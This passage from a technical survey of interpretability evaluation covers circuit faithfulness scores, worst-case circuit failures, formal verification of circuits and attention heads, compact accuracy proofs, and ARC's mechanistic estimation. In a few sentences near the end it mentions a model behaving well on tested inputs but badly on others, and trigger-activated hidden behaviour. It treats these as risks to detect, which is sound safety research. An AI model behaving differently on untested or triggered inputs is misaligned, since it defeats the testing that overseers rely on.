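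Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four automated search methods found. When both tests used resampling, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was one or two percentage points, or one or two prompts out of 100, so chance may explain many of these cases.

They attribute the wrong rankings to "context distortion", meaning that ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of activations that corrected the ranking, and the correction also held on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and a search like that might also reverse rankings that were right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rankings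 depend on the surrounding activations than that restoring those activations makes the rankings reliable.

Wu and colleagues study a common score for a circuit's unfaithfulness, |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|. The effect is how much the preference for the right answer grows when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. Suppose the model's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, although the effects differ by only 0.20. On another prompt, where the model's effect is 0.9 and the circuit's is 0.6, the difference is larger, at 0.30, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.33. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts mostly came from small denominators rather than defects in the circuit. Taking the maximum of this score would therefore often pick out prompts on which the model hardly shows the behaviour. The KL divergence does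 not divide by the model's effect.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of a task's inputs. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed. All four circuits found in trained models failed, including one that completes a range of years with a later year. That circuit also failed their tests for unnecessary connections and for whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Yet it did best of the three circuits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined for large errors. Both results can be true because a circuit can do slightly worse than the model on most inputs without ever being far off.

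### Three circuits and their worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the circuit for years and two others. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "Sean gave a basketball to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The docstring task is to predict which parameter a Python function's description should cover next.

They measured a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each circuit in two ways. In the main experiment, any corrupted prompt from the task could supply the replacement activations. In the second, the pairs matched as they had in the original datasets. For indirect objects, for example, only the names differed. The table gives the KL divergence between model and circuit:

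| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The choice of corrupted prompts changes the mean divergence for indirect objects by a factor of almost nine. The mean is poor with free pairing and looks good with matched pairs, but the largest divergence with matched pairs is 15 times the mean. An average-case evaluation on the original kind of data would therefore miss failures that are visible in the maximum.

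The sentences on which the circuit fails look ordinary. In the worst free pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives away a basketball. The model's top answer is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the paper lists, the circuit names the giver instead of the recipient. The corrupted sentence happens to share a name with the clean one in only four of these pairs, so shared names can't explain all the failures.

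uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the sentence involves a romantic gift. In the ten worst matched pairs, the gift is a kiss, a necklace or a ring eight times, although these make up only three of the eight possible objects. Among the ten worst free pairs, the basketball appears as often as the kiss. The pattern is suggestive, but nobody has identified the components responsible.

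The docstring failures have a different cause. Seven of the ten worst free pairs use the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and in all seven the circuit's top answer is "file", even though that word doesn't appear in the clean prompt. Information from the corrupted prompt reaches the answer by a route outside the circuit. The circuit for years does much better, and its top answer matches the model's even in its ten worst free pairs.

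The million pairs provide weaker statistical evidence than a million independent draws would, because they combine each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so every prompt appears in 1,000 pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent draws. By the percentile formula for random samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile would then be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence.

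That figure is exact only for independent draws. The grid reuses prompts, but it splits into 1,000 sets of 1,000 independent pairs, and a Chernoff bound that holds for each set also holds for their average. This gives a confidence of at least 79%. For rarer failures, 1,000 independent draws are too few, because even the largest value among them has only a 63% probability of exceeding the true 99.9th percentile.

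The matched experiment used a million independent pairs. With 95% confidence, at most about three in a million pairs from the same distribution have a divergence above the largest one observed. This is a strong claim about the distribution, but the observed maximum is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a formal verifier to bound the largest disagreement between a circuit and the full network over a whole region of inputs. They combine the two into one network with a shared input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ in that region.

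The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verification shows why the shared input matters. It computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the proposed circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the second neuron is already zero, so the circuit and the network agree. If each input can move by 0.1, the second neuron can reach 0.2, so the outputs can differ by up to 0.2. Bounding the two outputs separately would give a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for each, which allows a difference of 0.4. In the combined network, the shared first neuron cancels, which gives the exact bound of 0.2.

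To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and go through its components one by one, removing each if the remaining circuit still meets the tolerance. They compare two versions of this search. One checks the tolerance only at sampled inputs, while the other requires α,β-CROWN to prove it for every input in a small region around the samples. Each search ran on 100 batches of inputs, producing one circuit per batch:

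| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Time, sampled | Time, verified | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters |

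All the verified circuits hold over their regions, because the search makes a removal only if the verifier can prove it safe. On CIFAR-10, obtaining this guarantee takes about 13,000 times as long and adds fewer than three filters to the average circuit.

The low percentages for sampled circuits may exaggerate how wrong those circuits are. The search keeps removing components as long as the gap stays below δ, so it tends to stop with the gap just below δ. If the gap at a sampled input is 0.99δ, a tiny change to the input can raise it to 1.01δ, which counts as a failure just as a complete reversal of the answer does. The largest gap in each region would show which happened.

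Hadad and colleagues also require the circuit to work under ablation with every combination of outside activations that some input in a region can produce, rather than with just one replacement value. Of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero ablation, 46.4% met this standard, compared with 33.3% of those found with mean ablation. Verified circuits again all met it, but each took about an hour and a half to find.

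The two requirements together can also fix a problem with searching for small circuits. Without them, adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. In the paper's toy example, a network combines several signals with "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The signal x₂ alone reproduces the network's output. Adding one copy of x₁ makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding a second copy makes it faithful again. A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck with all three.

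This can't happen if the circuit has to work for every combination of values that the components outside it could individually take. Adding a component to the circuit then only replaces an arbitrary value with a particular one that the test already covered. Hadad and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the simple search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist. They get a lower bound on its size by looking for small groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member.

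All these experiments use small image classifiers, because the method can only handle networks that verifiers can handle.

### Certified claims about attention

For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* makes narrower claims about single attention heads. It typically claims that a head gives the most attention to the same token under every small change to the vectors that represent the input tokens. To prove this, it bounds the attention scores across all of these changes and uses the fact that attention weights sum to one.

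The paper examines heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier research had labelled both "duplicate-token heads", which attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. The test used 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, the certificate held on all 60 for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1. At 0.001, it held on 57 for head 0.10 and none for head 0.1. At 0.002, it held on none for either head.

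The paper describes this gap as invisible to single-input inspection, but the heads already differed on unchanged sentences. Head 0.10 attended to the expected token in all 60, and head 0.1 in only 36. Head 0.5 is a better comparison with head 0.10, because it attended to the expected token in 59 of the 60, yet its certificate held on only about 58% of sentences at the smallest radius. So two heads that look almost equally reliable on clean text can have very different margins.

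A missing certificate doesn't prove that attention changes, but in the first layer the bounds are close to the best possible. Over a wider set of first-layer queries at a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2%, and an attack failed to break 72.7%. In the second layer, the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%, so about 30% of the queries were neither certified nor broken.

The first-layer bounds come from a full mathematical derivation. Bounds across several layers depend on a remainder term for the error from approximating the earlier layers with a linear function. The paper estimates this term from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. It also derives a far looser remainder that needs no sampling. Attacks found no false certificate in 450 tests, which supports the sampled estimate but doesn't prove the multi-layer results.

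Stable attention isn't necessarily useful. A head certified to always attend to the same place may simply ignore the content of the input. In a tiny model with two heads, the more stable head was the less useful one, because the task required attention to follow a repeated token. In a repeat of the experiment with 20 random seeds, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the head that the analysis marked as inert, compared with 78.5% after removing the head chosen by the size of its gradient.

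### Circuits checked by a solver

Verifying a circuit on a finite list of prompts avoids having to choose a region of vectors. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* does this for two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and the right closing bracket. In a transformer with about 8,000 weights, a solver verified circuits for both tasks on all 128 possible inputs.

At the size of GPT-2, circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them often failed on a few others. The researcher, Neel Somani, made three attempts, each time adding the earlier test prompts to the selection data and testing on a fresh set:

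| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit got every prompt right only by keeping 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplifies the model. The last quotation circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt.

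Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. He removed the normalisation steps, replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose positions by explicit rules, and trained only the parts that belong to those programs. The final quotation circuit has three connections, running from the input through one MLP block and one program head to the output. The solver confirmed that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 listed prompts and that each connection is necessary for 640 of them.

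Running the circuit on every prompt would establish the first of these facts without a solver. The proof also covers continuous changes to the circuit's final vector, which a linear step converts into a score for each answer. If every coordinate moves by at most ε, the lead of answer y over answer t shrinks by at most ε·Σ|u_y − u_t|, where u_y and u_t are the weights that produce the two scores. The answer can't change while the original lead is larger than this bound. The smallest safe ε over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

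The proof covers the rebuilt model, not the one that training originally produced. The original model could also do most of the task without the two heads that Somani first selected for the quotation task. With them switched off, it still got 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. The rebuilt circuit is sufficient for the task, but the program heads are mostly unnecessary, so the same explanation would pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity. The circuit also fails on a short input that the solver found outside the list.

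In another experiment, Somani proposed a simple program to explain a different quotation circuit. The program agreed with every example in the dataset, so its average was perfect, but the solver's worst-case check refuted it with a counterexample just three symbols long.

### What a failure under a tiny change means

If a circuit matches its model on ordinary inputs but not on slightly altered ones, the explanation may be wrong or the test may be too demanding. For image classifiers, the altered inputs are usually pictures that someone could submit. A circuit that disagrees with the network on such a picture doesn't explain how the network handles it, and an attacker can search for such pictures. The disagreement refutes the claim that the circuit accounts for the network's behaviour throughout the region of altered inputs, but the circuit may still be accurate on most natural photographs.

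For language models, the same test proves less. The radii of 0.001 to 0.002 used for GPT-2 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token change, so the region contains no text except the original prompt. A head that fails there has a thin margin, but its description may still be right for every real sentence nearby. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also tests a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which is up to 3,500 times wider. Tests on this region distinguished two heads of a small language model that tests on the usual region could not. Most points in the wider region still aren't sentences, but it includes rewordings that people actually use.

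The failures on indirect objects are stronger evidence against a circuit, because the clean prompts are ordinary sentences from its own task. Defenders can still blame the ablation, since the replaced activations may disturb components that work properly in the full model. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing these in the corrupted prompt should do no harm. Defenders who blame the ablation therefore have to weaken the explanation to say that the circuit works only when the rest of the model supplies a suitable context. The circuit also fails on some matched pairs, where the place and the object stay the same.

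Requiring a circuit to match the model exactly on every input can also make it less useful as an explanation. The bracket circuit with 340 connections matched exactly on 512 fresh prompts, but a person trying to understand the model would learn more from a circuit a tenth of the size that fails on a few known prompts.

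## Compact proofs of average accuracy

An incomplete explanation of a network can still support a proof about the whole network if the proof assumes the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues use this approach to prove lower bounds on average accuracy. Their claim is distributional, but they prove it by worst-case reasoning, so it has no probability δ of being false because of an unlucky sample.

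### The form of the theorem

The theorem says that, for every network M′ with a given architecture,

C(M′) ≤ E[f(M′, x)], with x drawn from D.

The score f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the right-hand side is the network's accuracy. C is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. A proof for a particular network M consists of a mathematical argument Q, which shows that C never returns more than the true accuracy whatever the weights are, and a record of running C on M. If C returns 0.95, M is right on at least 95% of inputs.

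C could always return 0, which is a vacuous bound, or run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is slow. A compact proof gives a useful bound with far less computation. Q is short and covers every network of the same architecture, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. A compression bound depends instead on the length of the network's description.

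### Proving that a network finds the largest of four numbers

The main experiment uses the networks introduced earlier, which should output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP block. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The weights show that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to into the output. In the sequence (40, 12, 25, 7), 40 gets about a hundred million times as much attention as 25. This explanation omits the small effects of the order of the numbers and of a direct path from the last number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7.

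**The cubic proof.** The running time of this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To cover (40, 12, 25, 7), it checks (40, 12, 12, 7) and (40, 25, 25, 7) instead. Pick any wrong answer, and let vᵢ be the amount by which copying the i-th number favours it over 40. The head's total contribution is a weighted average,

s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is positive and grows with the attention that the number attracts. The numerator for the mixed sequence is a weighted average of the numerators for the two simpler ones, and the same weights work for the denominator. The mixed sequence's s therefore lies between the other two, so a wrong answer that loses in both simpler sequences also loses in the mixed one.

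The proof must also cover every order of the first three numbers, so it sets the effect of position to whatever most favours the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Unlike resample ablation, which measures what typically happens when the unexplained parts change, a pessimal ablation gives a guarantee, because the model cannot do worse than this on any real input.

There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences in which the maximum is 40, the last number is 7 and the other two numbers are below 40. The proof makes 40 checks, one for each value the other two numbers can take. If 38 checks pass, the proof counts the network as right on the 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences built from those 38 values. It counts the network as wrong on the remaining 468, although the network may get most of those right. Covering all maxima and last numbers takes about 179,000 checks.

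The sub-cubic proof is shorter because it checks whole groups of sequences at once instead of checking each value separately. One group might contain the sequences whose maximum is 40, whose last number is 7 and whose other two numbers are at most 37. The check combines the most attention that any number up to 37 receives with the most harmful content that copying any of those numbers could add, even if the two come from different numbers. If 40 still gets the highest output score, the proof counts all 4,332 sequences in the group as right, and otherwise it counts them all as wrong. It counts sequences that contain 38 or 39 as wrong in either case.

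Such a crude check becomes workable when there is a large enough gap between the maximum and the next smaller number in the sequence. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, copying the maximum typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, while copying another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. A number one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, still enough to overturn the lead. For a number three below, the effect is only about 1.1 points, too small to overturn the lead whichever number it is. Requiring gaps of this kind excludes about 6.9% of sequences.

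### Length against tightness

These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without centring | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 2^12 | 31.6% |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that a proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. A proof that runs every input treats the network as a table of 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or about a billion numbers. Because the network is a sum of separate paths, the cubic proof needs only five small tables with 12,800 numbers in total. One of these tables lists the attention from each possible last number to each other number. Knowing that attention hardly depends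 on the last number shortens the proof further, because one row can then replace most of that table.

This replacement is never exact, and Gross and colleagues tested whether a closer approximation gives a better bound. In the attention table, the strongest pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs of one type and similar length, networks in which this ratio was 100 higher had bounds about two percentage points higher. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds between networks. Faithfulness here means how closely the simplified table matches the real one, whereas faithfulness scores for circuits compare outputs on sampled prompts.

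The method also works for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

A bound of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unaccounted for, though the average network fails on only about 13,000. The bound alone doesn't rule out a failure on any particular sequence, including (40, 12, 25, 7). But the record of the run shows which groups passed, and every sequence in those groups has a worst-case proof. As with proofs that split the input space, anyone can reweight the groups to get a bound for another distribution.

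For the average alone, random sampling again gives a tighter bound. A million random sequences would include about 800 failures, which would show that the accuracy is about 99.9% or more, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

### Errors without structure

The bounds weaken mainly because small errors combine. Suppose a layer computes 32 new values, each a sum of the 32 old ones multiplied by +0.1 or −0.1. If the old values have size 1 and unrelated signs, most of the sum cancels and a new value typically has a size of about 0.57. If all 32 terms have the same sign, its size is 3.2. After four such layers, the typical size is 0.1, but a proof that bounds each layer separately has to allow for a size of 105.

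The attention table in the max-of-4 network is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and tried to bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of what remained. A large enough difference could make the head attend to the wrong number. For comparison, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its attention score.

| Method | Bound on the difference | Equivalent change in the number |
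|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three, bound the last step | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every step row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm is a looser limit on this stretch, but easier to compute. The last two methods take time proportional to the number of weights. With an error of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number 14 below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. The maximum is at least 14 above all the other numbers in only about 39% of sequences, which helps explain why the treatment of attention that takes the least computation gives a bound of only 31.6%.

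Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because they found no pattern in them that a short proof could use. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem. They suggest replacing the worst-case error terms with typical ones.

### Modular addition and group operations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP block. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier research had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP block but not how it turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

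Integrating over φ from −π to π gives ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part, which they handle separately, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute value has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance r from the point where a neuron samples it, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2r. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that covers every pair of inputs. In the main network, the bound was 48–70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual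 error was 3–5%. Some parts of the curve have too many rectangles and neighbouring parts too few, so the errors partly cancel, but they know of no efficient way to compute how much. Their result bounds the error of one component, not the network's accuracy.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks, of which 100 had neurons that fitted the explanation's pattern of frequencies. In 82% of the cases they examined in those 100, the real errors were below 10%. The median bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that doesn't use the integral.

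Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtain bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and have to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The proof program receives the network and a proposed explanation of how it works, and the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the right answer's lead over its rivals in that network, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If any rival's real score can be at most 4 points higher and the right answer's at most 5 points lower, the right answer still wins, and the program counts the input as correct.

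The idealised network treats all inputs alike, so running it once gives the lead for all 14,400 of them. On 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for running every input. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but for about half the bound was close to zero, even though running every input showed an average accuracy of 100%. The threefold speedup matters little at this size, but it grows with the number of possible rearrangements.

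Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with near-zero bounds and found that many departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the terms it required. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

### Proofs from crosscoders

In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of one shared set of features. The proof follows the features through the network and keeps track of how far the real activations could have moved away from them. If εₗ is the bound on this distance at layer l, then

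εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l),

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a difference. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in every layer, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. For real language models, the bounds for the full model are vacuous, though those for a single MLP layer are not.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The proof approximates each neuron by its dominant feature, the one with the largest effect on it, and treats the other features' effects as error. The paper derives a measure of interaction from this error term. By this measure, a feature interacts strongly with the dominant one if it has a large effect on a neuron whose output weights are also large.

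In crosscoders trained on a language model with 33 million weights, adding a penalty for such interactions during training raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the middle layer then preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. The measure also grouped features with related meanings, and the paper reports early signs that it could help detect hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. These uses don't depend on a non-vacuous proof for the whole model.

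### What a checker must redo

A checker has to read Q once and run C on the network's weights. This takes no random inputs or public seed, and the checker doesn't need to trust the explanation. For example, the sub-cubic proof uses a table of gaps. Finding good gaps by the simplest method takes longer than running every input, but checking them is fast, and the bound is valid for any table, though a bad table makes it weaker. Similarly, a false explanation can't make Wu and colleagues' program certify more accuracy than the network has.

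The checker must trust Q, but for the sub-cubic proof Gross and colleagues only sketch some of Q's steps. Q also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas C and the network run with rounded numbers. Gross and colleagues describe error bounds that would account for the rounding but leave them to future work.

### Does a short, tight proof measure understanding?

Gross and colleagues propose using the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound together to measure how well researchers understand a network. Both are necessary, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, and a lower bound of 0 on accuracy takes no computation.

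The group-operation networks provide the best evidence for this view. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds alike to certain blocks of rearrangements, called cosets. Its proponents had tested it by intervening on the network, and the results did not count against it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and got similar results. When they turned the explanation into a proof, the bound was vacuous for every network. The proof revealed gaps in the explanation that the interventions had not revealed, including how strongly neurons respond outside the cases it describes.

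A weak bound is much harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues say that it isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been needlessly severe. The max-of-4 results show how much such choices matter. "Centring" in the table is an algebraic step that lets parts of two terms cancel before the program takes the minimum of each. If the terms are +10 and −10 for one maximum and both 0 for another, their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Leaving out this step lowers the bound from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the proof's length and the number of unexplained dimensions stay about the same. The difference reflects the proof author's skill at least as much as knowledge of the network.

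Comparisons between proofs of different lengths can also be misleading. Across all 102 of Gross and colleagues' proof strategies, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they were also shorter and simplified the network more. More understanding went with better bounds only among proofs of the same type.

A proof does not need everything that helps a person understand a network. Gross and colleagues note that their proofs could use the main pattern in the attention table even if no one had noticed that it rises steadily with the size of the number, though this steady rise is what helps a reader understand the method. They also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

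*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares interpretability methods by the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation. It finds compact proofs promising because they take many of these qualities into account. (Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.) Accuracy corresponds fairly directly to a proof's tightness, and simplicity to its length. But the paper also values unification, which means connecting separate observations, and fruitfulness, which means success on observations that were not available when the explanation was devised. A proof about one network measures neither unification nor fruitfulness. Reusing the same proof on 151 networks and on longer sequences does test fruitfulness, but it does so by showing how widely the explanation applies, which the length and tightness of a single proof cannot show.

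## Estimating average behaviour from the weights without samples

Compact proofs are loose mainly because they allow for the worst combination of structureless errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the typical effect of these errors instead. Its methods estimate a network's average behaviour from the weights, without proving a bound or assuming that a sample of outputs is representative. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate, and used the word "heuristic" for the same idea in earlier papers.

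### The presumption of independence

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it has a working rule. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, gives the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This also applies to parts of a network. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on them doing so on other inputs.

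Suppose a network has a million equally likely inputs, and a rough argument from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, so the sample average is 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its original guess for the rest, so its answer is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. If the network in fact returns 1 on every input, this answer is far too low. ARC holds that there must then be a short explanation of why the network does so, and that the estimator should change its answer only when it receives that explanation. ARC is this strict because a model could behave well on every input its developers test and badly on others.

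The estimator needs a default assumption about everything it hasn't examined. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed treating two quantities as independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. ARC's standard example is a program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10^-6)^3 = 10^-18. Seeing one such catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million runs, or fewer if the structure of the conditions is understood.

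The estimate depends heavily on the presumption of independence. If the same feature of the input triggers all three conditions, they always occur together, and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of the network would have to include this shared cause. For example, suppose a circuit computes "(a and b) and (b and c)", where a, b and c are each true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming the brackets are independent gives 1/16. If the explanation includes the fact that both brackets use b, the estimator can account for the circuit needing only three things to be true, and the estimate becomes 1/8, which is exact.

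A new argument can move a mechanistic estimate up or down, whereas a proved bound stays true regardless of later discoveries. The estimate therefore isn't sound, and it has no confidence level either, so researchers have to judge estimators by other standards. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator that can predict that its answers are usually 10% too low should already have raised them. The paper also discusses the "no-coincidence principle", the conjecture that some heuristic argument can adequately explain every mathematical expression. Without a principle like this, there would be no reason to expect an explanation whenever the presumption of independence fails.

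### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set a more concrete standard, which is that a mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ, which receives a context c and a random input x. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that G meets these conditions for every tolerance ε:

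- **Time.** G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- **Error.** E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ].
- **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the average squared error of an estimate made from 1/ε² sampled inputs. With ε = 0.01, G may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network fails on half its inputs, G's typical error must be at most half a percentage point, which is the typical error of an estimate from 10,000 samples.

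ARC gives an example of how an explanation could help. A circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Distinguishing this from 50% by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, G can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't include a reason why 49% of the combinations give 1, because there may be none. If G has time for only 512 runs, it has to guess the outputs for the other half, and its advantage over sampling is small. This is why ARC asks only that G match sampling in general, while expecting it to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

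Matching sampling isn't enough for rare failures. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million and ε is 0.01. The error condition allows a typical error of one in 100,000, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. The principle is useful for safety only if ARC is right that estimators which match sampling everywhere will far outperform sampling on trained networks.

The context c prevents π from simply containing the network's average output for G to return. With many possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long, so π has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them. ARC can't require accuracy for every context, because c might encode an arbitrary program and π has to be fixed before anyone chooses c. The error condition therefore averages over contexts.

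In another version, called "train and explain", the average also covers the random choices made during training. An explaining algorithm uses the training run to build up π alongside the weights, and takes about as long as training. ARC describes doubling the computation as well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

Either way, the guarantee is about a distribution of contexts. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of contexts can have a squared error 100 or more times the average, but the guarantee doesn't limit the error on any particular context. A sampling certificate can also be wrong, but that risk comes from random inputs that a checker can draw again, whereas the risk here can come from the weights, which are fixed for the network being studied.

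ARC also doesn't require that G can check the explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explaining algorithm with access to the search can report this, but it has no short argument that G could verify, so G has to accept the report unchecked. Requiring checkable explanations would mean multiplying G's running time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC instead bases its accuracy guarantee on how well the explaining algorithm does on average over training runs.

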